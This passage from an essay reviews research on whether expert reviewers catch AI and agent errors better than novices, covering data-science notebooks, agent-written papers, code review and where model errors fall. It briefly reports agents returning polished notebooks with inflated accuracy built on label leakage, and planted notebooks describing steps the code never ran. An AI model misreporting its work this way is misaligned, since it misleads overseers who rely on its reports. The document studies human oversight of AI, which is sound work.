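The experiment would need many more experienced readers than existing studies had. Suppose each reader judges 40 cases without a suggestion and 40 with a wrong one, and the drop in accuracy from wrong advice varies between readers with a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting a ten-point difference in that drop between beginners and experts, with the usual 80% power, would then take about 35 readers in each group. Dratsch and colleagues had five very experienced readers, and Kim and colleagues had three.

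A realistic error rate is harder to achieve. If an AI is wrong once in 20 cases, a reader must judge 800 cases to see 40 wrong suggestions, which is probably why experimenters use AI that is wrong so often. One compromise would be to give some readers a high error rate and others a low one, with more readers in the low-rate group because each would see fewer errors. Comparing the groups would show whether experts keep their advantage when errors are rare.

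If skill makes people harder to mislead, those who score higher on the first test will lose fewer points to wrong advice. If they lose as many points as beginners, they will still make fewer mistakes, but only because they started with higher scores. If the best readers lose the most, an organisation that relies on its strongest people to check AI output might do better to have them work on some cases without AI.

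## What experts and novices noticed when an agent did the whole task

A radiologist who sees an AI suggestion knows which question it answers and has the X-ray in front of her. Someone who reviews an agent's finished analysis is judging dozens of decisions, most of which she never saw the agent make, such as which rows of data to keep, how to define what it was measuring, which method to use and what to mention in the summary.

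These decisions depend on each other. If the agent drops the wrong rows at the start, every later calculation can be correct while the conclusion is wrong. More decisions also mean more chances for error. An agent that makes 40 decisions, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, will finish with no errors only about 45% of the time. A reviewer who checks ten of the 40 at random has a one in four chance of reaching any particular error, so knowing which ten to check helps a lot.

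An expert should know this better than a novice, so expertise would be more useful here than in the experiments with single suggestions. But the expert still has to check the product, which takes time if it is long.

### A hiring test with a missing column

Ma and colleagues watched 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers work on an exercise that their company had used to hire data scientists. Job applicants had several days to do it without AI, while the participants had 30 minutes and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running as an agent on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

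The exercise was to build a first version of a model that predicts which employees will leave, to help decide whether the idea deserved more investment. The data covered the time employees spent in meetings, on email and on other shared work. Each participant had to submit a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation.

The data did not show who had left. The instructions stated this and made dealing with the gap part of the task. In earlier trials, the researchers found that an agent given only the instructions fills the gap in a way that makes the results meaningless, then returns a polished notebook with a reported accuracy of about 90% or more.

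Eight participants counted as experts on the researchers' questionnaire: all five data scientists, two product managers and one software engineer. The other 12 counted as novices.

### Label leakage

A predictive model learns from cases with recorded outcomes, called labels. Label leakage happens when the data the model uses to make predictions already gives away the label. In this exercise the agent had no labels, so it made some up from its data, then trained the model on the same data.

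Suppose an agent decides that any employee who works more than ten hours a week outside normal hours is likely to leave. It labels these employees "leaves" and trains a model to predict the label, but includes everyone's after-hours work in the model's inputs.

| Employee | After-hours work per week | Label the agent made up | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 hours | Leaves | Leaves | Stayed |
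| B | 3 hours | Stays | Stays | Left |
| C | 12 hours | Leaves | Leaves | Left |
| D | 6 hours | Stays | Stays | Stayed |
| E | 16 hours | Leaves | Leaves | Stayed |
| F | 2 hours | Stays | Stays | Stayed |

The model's predictions match the labels for all six employees, so the agent reports 100% accuracy. But the model has only learned the agent's own ten-hour rule. It is right about what really happened to three of the six, while predicting that nobody would leave would have been right about four.

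Nobody doing the real exercise could fill in the last column, so the score was the best clue. People leave jobs because of a better offer, an illness or a partner's move, which are probably hard to predict from their meeting and email hours. A sound model should therefore make many mistakes, and a nearly perfect score is a warning sign. Even 90% can mean very little, because if one employee in ten leaves, predicting that everyone stays is right 90% of the time.

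A reviewer could also ask what the agent had compared the predictions with, because no score can measure how well the model predicts departures without a record of them. Someone with no training in data science could ask this after carefully reading a sentence in the instructions.

The agent could have avoided the leak by leaving out the columns that define the label, or by defining the label from a later week and giving the model only earlier weeks. Ma and colleagues did not accept a notebook that dropped a combined "risk score" but kept the columns that went into it. Neither method of avoiding the leak provides data on real departures, so a sound notebook also had to include a statement that its results were only a prototype.

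### Understanding the notebook or finishing it

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants about their own notebooks, including which model they had used, what stood in for the missing label and whether the model had a leak. Experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Three of the eight experts scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 82%. No novice scored above 60%.

The low-scoring experts had left most of the work to the agent. One of them, a data scientist with more than ten years in the role, gave the task to three sub-agents, chose not to look at their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. Three experts and five novices failed even the easiest question, which was whether the data recorded who had left.

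Participants who understood their notebooks better usually completed less of the work. The seven with the highest understanding scores completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 who got far enough to be scored. Two designers, both novices, submitted complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding. An expert data scientist answered every question correctly but completed an eighth of the work.

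That data scientist said he found it hard to go back into an analysis that the AI had built from the start, and that he would have known at once what to look at if he had explored the data himself. His account gives some support to the view that judging work depends on doing it, although he had the skills for the task and was missing the experience of doing this particular analysis.

The researchers also sorted participants by how they reviewed the agent's work.

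| How they reviewed | People | Of whom experts | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked over the surface | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
| Criticised and redirected the agent | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

The remaining participant refused to have the agent build anything. Validity here means how soundly the notebook handled the missing label, the leak and model testing. Only experts criticised and redirected the agent, but three of the eight experts reviewed its work only superficially, as did six of the 12 novices. Those three experts are probably the ones who scored zero.

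### Who noticed the leak

Fifteen of the 20 participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of those 15 had the leak in their notebooks, and none of the 11 noticed it.

| | Experts | Novices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Trained a model | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Model had the leak | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Model had no leak | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Recognised the problem | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Ma and colleagues also write that 78% of novices and 67% of experts failed to realise that their model had this flaw. These percentages, seven of nine and four of six, count the people whose notebooks had a leak, not the people who failed to notice it. No novice recognised the problem, so the two whose notebooks had no leak may have avoided it by luck. Two experts recognised it, and the counts suggest they were the same two whose models had no leak. If so, four of six experts and all nine novices failed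 to notice the problem.

Either way, the evidence that experts are better at catching a leak is weak. If one more novice had happened to avoid it, the share of notebooks with a leak would have been the same in both groups. Both people who recognised the problem were data scientists, but two participants picked at random from the 20 would both be experts about one time in seven. An experiment would need roughly 250 people in each group to reliably tell a rate of 67% from one of 78%.

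Asking AI to check the work did not help much. One novice had agents criticise each other, and another asked the agent whether its prototype met all the requirements. Both submitted complete notebooks, but neither found the leak. The researchers used a language model to propose grades, which two of them then checked. They corrected 15 of 160 grades, mostly because the language model had judged the predictive model's soundness too leniently or too harshly, and it sometimes missed the leak.

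Participants who trusted AI more beforehand felt more confident in their notebooks afterwards, although their notebooks were not measurably better. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they usually are, and none was more involved. Experts showed no such pattern. The unfamiliar task may partly explain the novices' lower involvement, but managers should probably discount what people working outside their field say about how closely they supervise their agents.

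### Faults that only a comparison would reveal

The participants then did two exercises without AI on a different question: which employees were using Copilot, and whether that was related to how they worked together. They edited a plan and criticised a finished notebook. Ma and colleagues presented both as an agent's work and had planted eight errors in them. Five were stated in the text of both documents. The other three were only in the notebook, and a reader could find them only by checking a claim against its evidence.

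| Seeded error | Found in either document (of 20 people) | Found in the notebook (of 20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed employees who never used Copilot, which makes an adoption rate impossible to calculate | 14 | 5 |
| Used a single measure of adoption | 12 | 8 |
| Compared departments but not levels of seniority | 12 | 9 |
| Treated a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 | 2 |
| Chose a bar chart of correlations to show decision-makers | 8 | 4 |
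| Stretched the chart's axis, so that tiny differences looked large | 3 | 3 |
| Described steps that the code did not carry out | 0 | 0 |
| Never stated that the analysis had found no relationship | 0 | 0 |

On average, participants found 51% of the errors stated in the text and 5% of those that required a comparison. This overstates the difference, because participants had two chances to find the stated errors. In the notebook alone, the figures are 28% and 5%, which is still a large gap but about half the size.

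Twelve people objected to the removal of non-users when it was a step in the plan, but only five objected to it in the notebook. Some may have felt they had already made the point. A bad decision may also be easier to see in a plan than in a finished notebook, where it takes up one line among many.

In the last error in the table, the notebook showed correlations of about −0.005, or practically no relationship. The written interpretation explained what a high or a negative correlation would have meant, but not what the analysis had found. Spotting this takes little more than reading the number and the paragraph together, so it is a bounded check. Ma and colleagues do not report these catches separately for experts and novices, but nobody found the last two errors, so the experts must have missed them too. People who could have done the analysis themselves did not compare its conclusion with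 its results, which supports the view that checking is partly a separate skill or habit.

The exercises produced no false alarm rate, because the researchers counted only the errors they had planted.

### What the study cannot separate

Ma and colleagues appropriately present their findings as hypotheses. The participants came from one company and used one agent for one task. They rated their own expertise, and the experts tended to trust AI more. Only one of the eight experts had low trust, so the study can't show how experts who distrust agents would behave.

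The thirty-minute limit on a task designed to take days may also have hidden an advantage of expertise, although many real reviews are just as rushed. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) reports on 36 students in a graduate course who analysed data with an AI assistant. Students with more technical experience did better when they had plenty of time, but time pressure could remove the gap. Familiarity with AI did not predict success.

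Each participant also judged a different notebook, which they had helped to make. In a cleaner test, experts and novices would review the same finished notebooks, half of them with a leak, and say what is wrong with each. This would give a catch rate and a false alarm rate. Some reviewers could have 20 minutes and others two hours. But the test would remove one advantage of experts, who can steer the agent towards work they can check.

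### Reviewers who had already answered the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions well, then graded the agent's version as if they were reviewing for the conference.

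Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early ideas resembled those of the human researchers. The reviewers objected mainly to what the agents counted as evidence. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting when data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". In the other paper, about the personalities that language models can take on, the traits studied seemed hand-picked.

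A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished papers, had raised many of the same problems. It too described the traits as hand-picked, and it pointed out that six failed statistics do not prove a general claim. But it listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and it usually recommended a "weak reject" when the human experts thought the paper should clearly be rejected. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

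The human experts therefore noticed errors and also had a sense of which ones ruined the work. This matters when the product is long, because a reviewer may have thirty complaints and time to act on three. It could also be the part of reviewing that depends most on experience doing the work, since it requires knowing what a good answer to the question would look like.

The evidence for this is limited. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers and were also co-authors of the study. No one less qualified graded the papers, so it is unclear how much expertise it took to reject them. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which anyone could have noticed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, with two bad papers, they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or simply rejected everything. The human reviewers also had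 no good agent paper to accept, so the same uncertainty applies to them. A second run of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, produced most of the same failures.

Experts who lack this close knowledge of a question are less consistent. When NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. The person reviewing an agent's report will more often be like a committee member than like someone who has spent months on the same problem.

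### Developers reviewing code they did not write

Software developers routinely review each other's work, and many now review code from agents. They usually review it in a pull request, a proposed change that someone examines before merging it into the program.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a statement that must be true when a program runs, such as "the total is never negative". The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, and they were similarly confident in both cases. If we treat these figures as a catch rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, d′ is about 0.6, roughly half that of the hypothetical Reviewer B. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more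 confident.

An assertion is a single line, so these errors were not buried in a lot of code. Even so, being able to program was evidently not enough to judge an assertion reliably.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) did find a difference between experts and novices. Some programmers debugged with help from GPT-4o mini and others without it, and software that can prove a program correct checked each fix. On most measures, people without the AI did as well or better. Experts could often "smell a rat" and ignore invented answers, while novices were at serious risk of failing. However, the sample was small, the model was weak by current standards, and the participants were fixing bugs themselves rather than reviewing a finished product.

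Neither experiment shows whether senior developers find more bugs than junior ones in a whole change written by an agent. In the Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues, reviewers of different seniority looked at identical code, but the experiment recorded their ratings and comments instead of the bugs they found.

Public records show how people behave on real projects, but they can't isolate the effect of skill. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted agent pull requests. Core developers, who do most of a project's work, were more likely to suggest alternative solutions during review. Peripheral developers tended to merge changes even when verification was incomplete. But the two groups gave agents different work, with core developers mostly delegating documentation and tests, where an unnoticed error may do less damage.

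In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and Malik (2026) studied 22,953 pull requests from 1,719 people who program mainly by instructing agents. The less experienced people produced more code and left more of the checking to the project's reviewers. How many errors get through may therefore depend more on the reviewers' expertise than on the agent user's.

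Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, whereas 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human work. Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. Neither label fits well if that developer did not read the code closely.

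Agarwal and colleagues later analysed thousands of blog posts and online discussions, and proposed that a team's expertise and the way it organises review determine whether agents improve or damage its software. Their theory is based on what practitioners say and still needs testing.

Experienced developers may gain much of their advantage before any review begins. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 developers, all with at least three years' professional experience. These developers planned the work, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept complex tasks for themselves, but did not always read the code the agents wrote. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), some juniors also described avoiding agents when the changes might grow too large to review, and checking answers against a web search, a second model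 or a colleague. Juniors rated their confidence in evaluating AI code from 2 to 5 out of 5, and seniors from 3 to 5, but these ratings are weak evidence of how many errors either group would find.

Human reviewers and AI reviewers also miss different bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from real pull requests. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were found only later. Claude Opus 5, limited to its five most important findings, caught about 80% of the bugs people had caught and 64% of those they had missed. Together, people and the agent would have found 82% of all the bugs.

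The human rate of 50% results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it can't show whether people or agents review better. The 64% is more informative because it means an AI reviewer could have found many of the errors that people missed. These percentages don't count false alarms, and a developer who receives five findings still has to work out which are real.

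## Do AI errors look like the errors experts know?

Reviewers seldom check every step. An experienced reviewer knows which mistakes people tend to make together, so she uses one part of the work to judge another. If a colleague has handled the difficult part of a tax report correctly, she assumes he also added up the receipts correctly. This usually works, because people who can do the hard step have generally practised the easy one for years. An agent does not build up its abilities in that order, so it may do the hard step well and still get the addition wrong.

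### Skipping the easy step

Suppose an accountant reviews 250 tax reports from junior colleagues and 250 from an agent. Each report has a hard step, deciding whether an allowance applies, and an easy step, adding up receipts. She always checks the allowance and accepts the report if that decision is right. Otherwise, she checks everything else too. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Junior colleagues | Agent |
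|---|---|---|
| Reports with the right allowance | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, reports with a wrong total for receipts | 2 (1%) | 16 (8%) |
| Reports with the wrong allowance | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, reports with a wrong total for receipts | 18 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| All reports with a wrong total for receipts | 20 (8%) | 20 (8%) |

The agent and the colleagues each get 20 receipt totals wrong in 250 reports. But 18 of the colleagues' mistakes are in reports where the allowance is also wrong, and the accountant finds those. By skipping the receipts in the other 200 reports, the accountant misses two wrong totals from the colleagues and 16 from the agent. Comparing overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

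Her habit makes sense for her colleagues' work. If checking a report's receipts takes five minutes, checking all 200 of her colleagues' reports takes nearly 17 hours and finds two faults, which is more than eight hours per fault. The same checks on the agent's reports find a fault about once an hour.

Only someone who can judge the allowance can make this mistake, because that expertise gives them a reason to skip the easier step of adding up the receipts. A novice who doesn't understand the tax rules might add up the receipts because that is all he can check, and so find all 20 of the agent's wrong totals. But he would also accept 50 wrong allowances, so the accountant is still the better reviewer.

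### Hard questions right, easy questions wrong

The best-known evidence that AI fails in this way comes from models that are now old. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and small editing jobs. They scored each item's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often they expected an average person to fail it. A three-letter anagram scored 18 and a seven-letter one 50.

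The models got fewer answers right on items that were harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to where they would fail. But reviewers could not safely skip checking at any difficulty level. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right. GPT-4 improved on the previous GPT model mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear improvement on most easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model that can add 50-digit numbers may fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user writes the same sum with a plus sign.

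Newer models in the study were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding a question they could not answer. People checking the answers often missed the errors on difficult questions. An expert who skips the easy steps might therefore miss errors there, while a layperson misses more on the hard ones.

In a later online document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. These examples show that the problem persisted in later models, but not how common it was.

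Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested more recent models on 339 math questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. About half a million students sit the exam each year, so the share who got each question wrong is a good measure of how hard it is for people. With time to reason, GPT-5.1 solved 93.2% of the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 87.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 99.4%.

Among models with almost the same score, one made most of its mistakes on questions that students also found hard, while another solved the hardest questions and failed on ones that students found easy. For models with time to reason, the student error rate explained only 18% of the variation in how often they solved each question. Extra reasoning sometimes led a model away from a right answer on an easy question.

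Where errors fall matters more for work on which agents still often fail than for work on which they make hardly any errors. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 99.4% and missed about two questions, which a reviewer of school mathematics could accept whichever questions they were.

*KCSAT-ML* concerns mistakes on easy questions, but success on hard ones can also mislead a reviewer. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) looked at the third of exam items that people found hardest. In one subject area, 32% of these items were solved by more than 90% of models. A right answer to a problem that nearly every model can solve is weak evidence that a particular agent is reliable, though the same answer from a junior colleague would impress a reviewer.

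All three studies compared separate questions, but the accountant needs to know how often an agent that gets the hard part of a report right makes a mistake in an easy part of the same report. That rate could be lower than these results suggest, because the parts of a report share data and context, or higher, because a long task gives the agent more chances to make mistakes.

### How people react to easy mistakes

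A surprising mistake on an easy task might make people more cautious about relying on AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to reduce people's use of an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks would. They showed 577 US adults the tool's attempts at ten diagrams. Each person saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

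The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 whenever it produced the right one. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid $0.25, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Two other results suggest that easy mistakes did have some effect. Easy mistakes lowered people's ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than hard mistakes did. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy mistakes bid less than those who had seen five hard ones, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

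A bid is a poor measure of how carefully someone would check. Participants didn't have to find any faults, because a summary told them how often the tool had failed. They also wrote their own instructions for the tool, so a low bid could reflect doubt about those instructions. The experiment shows only that mistakes on easy tasks don't necessarily make people much warier of a tool.

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by separating two features of a tool. Alignment is how well its failures match what the user expects, and clarity is how sure the user is about where it fails. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people use it without worry because they know this. In the experiment, errors depended on the complexity of the diagram, which anyone could see. In an agent's report, the reviewer may never discover some errors, and the ones she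 finds may not follow a visible pattern.

### Tasks on which people and models make the same mistakes

Several 2026 studies suggest that an expert's experience of human errors should carry over quite well to AI errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios and asked them to choose the more likely of two endings. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup will get colder, but both people and models tended to choose the wrong ending. Both did well when the soup was on the stove.

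People were right 71% of the time, and gemma-4-12b, a small open model, was right 61% of the time. Their accuracy across question types was closely correlated (0.89). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time, but their answers resembled people's less. This is partly unavoidable, because a model that makes few errors has fewer to share with people. Still, an organisation would probably choose one of the stronger models, whose errors reviewers would find less familiar.

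*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on 160 problems about the most plausible explanation for something. People were right 82.5% of the time on problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved, but only 47.8% on those it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing. Across all the models, people's accuracy on each problem had a correlation of 0.67 with the models' accuracy.

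If people and agents fail on the same problems, a reviewer knows roughly where to look for errors but is also likely to make the same mistakes herself. By contrast, the accountant would not expect the agent's wrong receipts but would recognise the error immediately if she checked. An expert may do better than the participants in these studies, who did not need any special training, but the studies can't show how much better.

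Errors can be similar in kind as well as in location. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The data came from more than 1,700 people and several open reasoning models. For each puzzle, the researchers started with a short program that applies the correct rule, then used a language model to search for small changes that would reproduce the wrong answers exactly.

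The method explained about half of the wrong answers from both people and models. Both groups tended to adopt a rule that was too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, a person seems to have chosen the object furthest to the right instead of the rarest one, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. An expert who has seen students generalise too early would recognise this error in an agent's analysis. However, the method could only explain errors that were close to the correct rule. It leaves the other half unexplained, and people and models may differ most there.

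People and models may struggle with the same items but make different errors on them. In *FriendBench* (2026), both judged from recorded conversations whether two speakers already knew each other. For written transcripts, the correlation between people's and models' accuracy on each conversation was only 0.20. The models tended to answer "stranger", while people made both kinds of mistake about equally often. Once the researchers allowed for this difference, the correlation rose to 0.61. A reviewer who knew which conversations were difficult would therefore still need to learn which answer the models tend to give.

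### Errors that look different

In mathematics, there is some evidence that models' mistakes resemble each other more than people's do. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 solutions that high school students wrote in exams and 224 solutions to the same problems by models of varying strength. Experts graded both sets. The researchers then converted each faulty passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. The models' errors formed tight groups, while the students' were spread widely.

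Four AI systems also graded the solutions, and all four agreed with the experts more often on the models' solutions than on the students'. Gemini 3 Pro's grade differed from the expert's by at least two points on 12.8% of the models' solutions and 28.7% of the students'. A second human grader marked 50 of the students' solutions and never differed from the first by that much.

If models' errors are less varied, an expert might learn them faster than she learned students' errors. But the researchers told the models to write like students, which may have made their solutions more alike than an agent's normal work. AI systems also measured the variation, and they may rate text from other models as more uniform than a teacher would. Nobody tested whether human experts found the models' errors easier to spot.

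In a much larger comparison, this time of software, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) ran automatic checking tools on more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java for *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*. The human-written samples came from over 17,000 public projects, and the rest were functions that ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder wrote from descriptions of the human code.

| | More typical of people's code | More typical of AI code |
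|---|---|---|
| Structure | Longer, with more complicated branching | Shorter, simpler and more repetitive |
| Common defects | Flawed algorithms, poor handling of errors | Unused parts, leftover debugging code, mistakes in assigning variables |
| Security | Fewer high-risk weaknesses | More high-risk weaknesses, such as passwords written into the code |

A programmer who has learned to look for trouble in complicated branches could miss a password written into a short, tidy function. Whether AI code did worse than people's code depended on the language. The tools flagged about 4,000 fewer defective samples in AI code than in people's code for Python, but about 22,000 more for Java.

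The tools search a program's text for known patterns without running it. They can't check whether a function with no flagged patterns does what the user wanted, which is often what a reviewer most needs to know. The study also compared code from real projects, which people had probably revised over time, with functions the models wrote on their own. This may explain part of the difference in complexity.

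*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that researchers most often report functional and stability bugs (roughly, code that does the wrong thing and code that crashes). It also describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models to write code. Respondents found most bugs easy to identify, especially with an editor that checks code as they type. The hardest to diagnose were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, mistakes that human developers also tend to make.

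This is a reason to worry less about strange AI errors, at least in code, where tools can find many of them automatically. An invented function name stops the program, but a forgotten edge case can go unnoticed until a customer runs into it. However, the practitioners could only describe bugs they had found, so they could not report that a kind of error was hard to diagnose if they didn't know it existed.

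### Citations that nobody checked

In one study, experts overlooked an error they would probably have caught if they had looked for it. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and asked an AI system 12 questions about them, so they knew the subject better than most reviewers would.

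The ten experts first commented freely on the answers as they read them, then went through them again with a checklist of error types. The table shows how many experts noticed each type of error.

| Error in the AI's answers | Noticed freely | Noticed with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the paper's main point | 8 | 1 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
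| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

Only one expert noticed an invented citation without help, and that was by chance, because the error was in the expert's own name. With the checklist, eight experts noticed one, according to the paper's table, although the text lists only five. A second reading alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because experts using the checklist found no additional cases of invented terms or statistics, each of which only one expert had noticed before. However, those errors may have been less common.

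Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest two reasons for the oversight. The experts may not have known that language models often invent citations, and they did not have time to check references in a two-hour session. The study did not test either reason. Three of the ten experts regularly used language models for scholarly work, so some of them may have heard of the problem.

The oversight also resembles the accountant's. A colleague who summarises a paper correctly has usually read it and copied the reference from it, so a reader has little reason to look the reference up. The AI system could describe a paper reasonably well and still get its authors, journal or page numbers wrong. The experts knew enough to catch these errors, but their experience of human work gave them no reason to check.

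The system ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a small model that was already old when the paper appeared. Newer models may invent fewer citations, but reviewers are more likely to miss errors when they are rare. The study also didn't count false alarms, so it can't show whether the checklist led the experts to doubt sound citations.

### Can an expert relearn the patterns?

Experts learn the patterns of human error through long practice, and they could in principle learn an agent's patterns the same way. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition are a regular environment and good feedback. Here, the agent's errors would have to follow a pattern that lasts long enough to learn, and the expert would have to find out when she had missed an error.

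How long this takes depends on what she has to learn. If 8% of the agent's reports with a correct allowance have the wrong receipt total, the accountant needs to check the receipts in about 36 such reports to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At ten reports a week, she would know in less than a month that a correct allowance does not guarantee correct receipts.

Learning which receipts to check takes longer. If the wrong totals have five equally common causes, such as skipped refunds or misread currencies, each affects 1.6% of these reports. She would then need to review about 186 reports, more than four months' work, to have a 95% chance of seeing any particular cause at least once. The firm may well have switched to a newer model by then.

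How well her knowledge carries over to a new model depends on how similar the two models are. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models commonsense questions with a trap, such as the one in the title, where walking would leave the car at home. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker open models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. An expert who had learned how another model fails would probably have had to start again with Claude Opus 4.7, at least for questions of this kind. The study also found no link between how natural a question sounded and how hard it was for the models, so she can't assume the agent will handle a request well because it looks ordinary.

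The general lesson, that experts should not treat a correct hard step as evidence that the easy ones are correct, is more likely to last. Models from three families failed on easy items in the study by Zhou and colleagues, and so did some of the much stronger models tested by Park and colleagues. An expert who has learned this lesson can apply it to a new model on its first day. She would lose some of the speed that makes expert review worthwhile, because she would have to check steps that she used to skip. Telling experts about such failures in advance might save them the months of practice, if that kind of teaching works.

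Two studies would show how much experts can relearn. Researchers could collect reports on the same tasks from people and from several successive versions of an agent, and check every step for errors. They could then measure how often an easy step is wrong when the hard step in the same report is right, which is the rate that matters to the accountant. They could also train a program to distinguish people's errors from one version's errors and test it on the next version. If it still worked, the agent's errors would have lasting features that an expert might also learn.

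The more direct test would have experts review reports from one version of an agent for several months, with feedback on the errors they missed. They would then review reports from its successor alongside equally skilled experts who had practised only on human work. The test would need to measure both groups' catch rates separately for easy and hard steps. It would also need to measure their false alarm rates, to show whether practice had made the experts better at finding errors or just more suspicious.

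If the practised experts caught more of the new version's easy errors, firms could treat experience with agents as a lasting skill. If their advantage held only for the old version, firms would need to reconsider which steps people check each time they changed models.

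## Do novices gain most where they can check least?

Someone who has never built a financial model might need a week to learn how, so an agent that builds one in ten minutes saves her that week. The same agent might save a financial analyst an afternoon, but the analyst can look through the model and find a wrong formula, which the novice probably cannot do. The novice paradox is that people would gain most from agents on the work they are least able to check.

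The paradox holds only if AI helps less skilled people more and those people catch fewer of its errors. Researchers have mostly tested these two claims separately, on different people and different tasks.

### Who gains most

The best-known evidence on gains from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support workers while their company introduced an AI tool. The tool suggested replies during live chats, and the workers could edit or ignore them.

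Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced ones resolved about 30% more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 14% and 34% in an earlier version. New workers with the tool did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. They still followed the tool's suggestions more closely over time, which resembles automation bias, although they were the workers best able to spot bad suggestions.

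Some of the gain seems to have come from learning. When outages stopped the suggestions, workers still did better than before they got the tool, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. A novice who learns better answers from an AI tool may also become better at judging its answers, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not test this.

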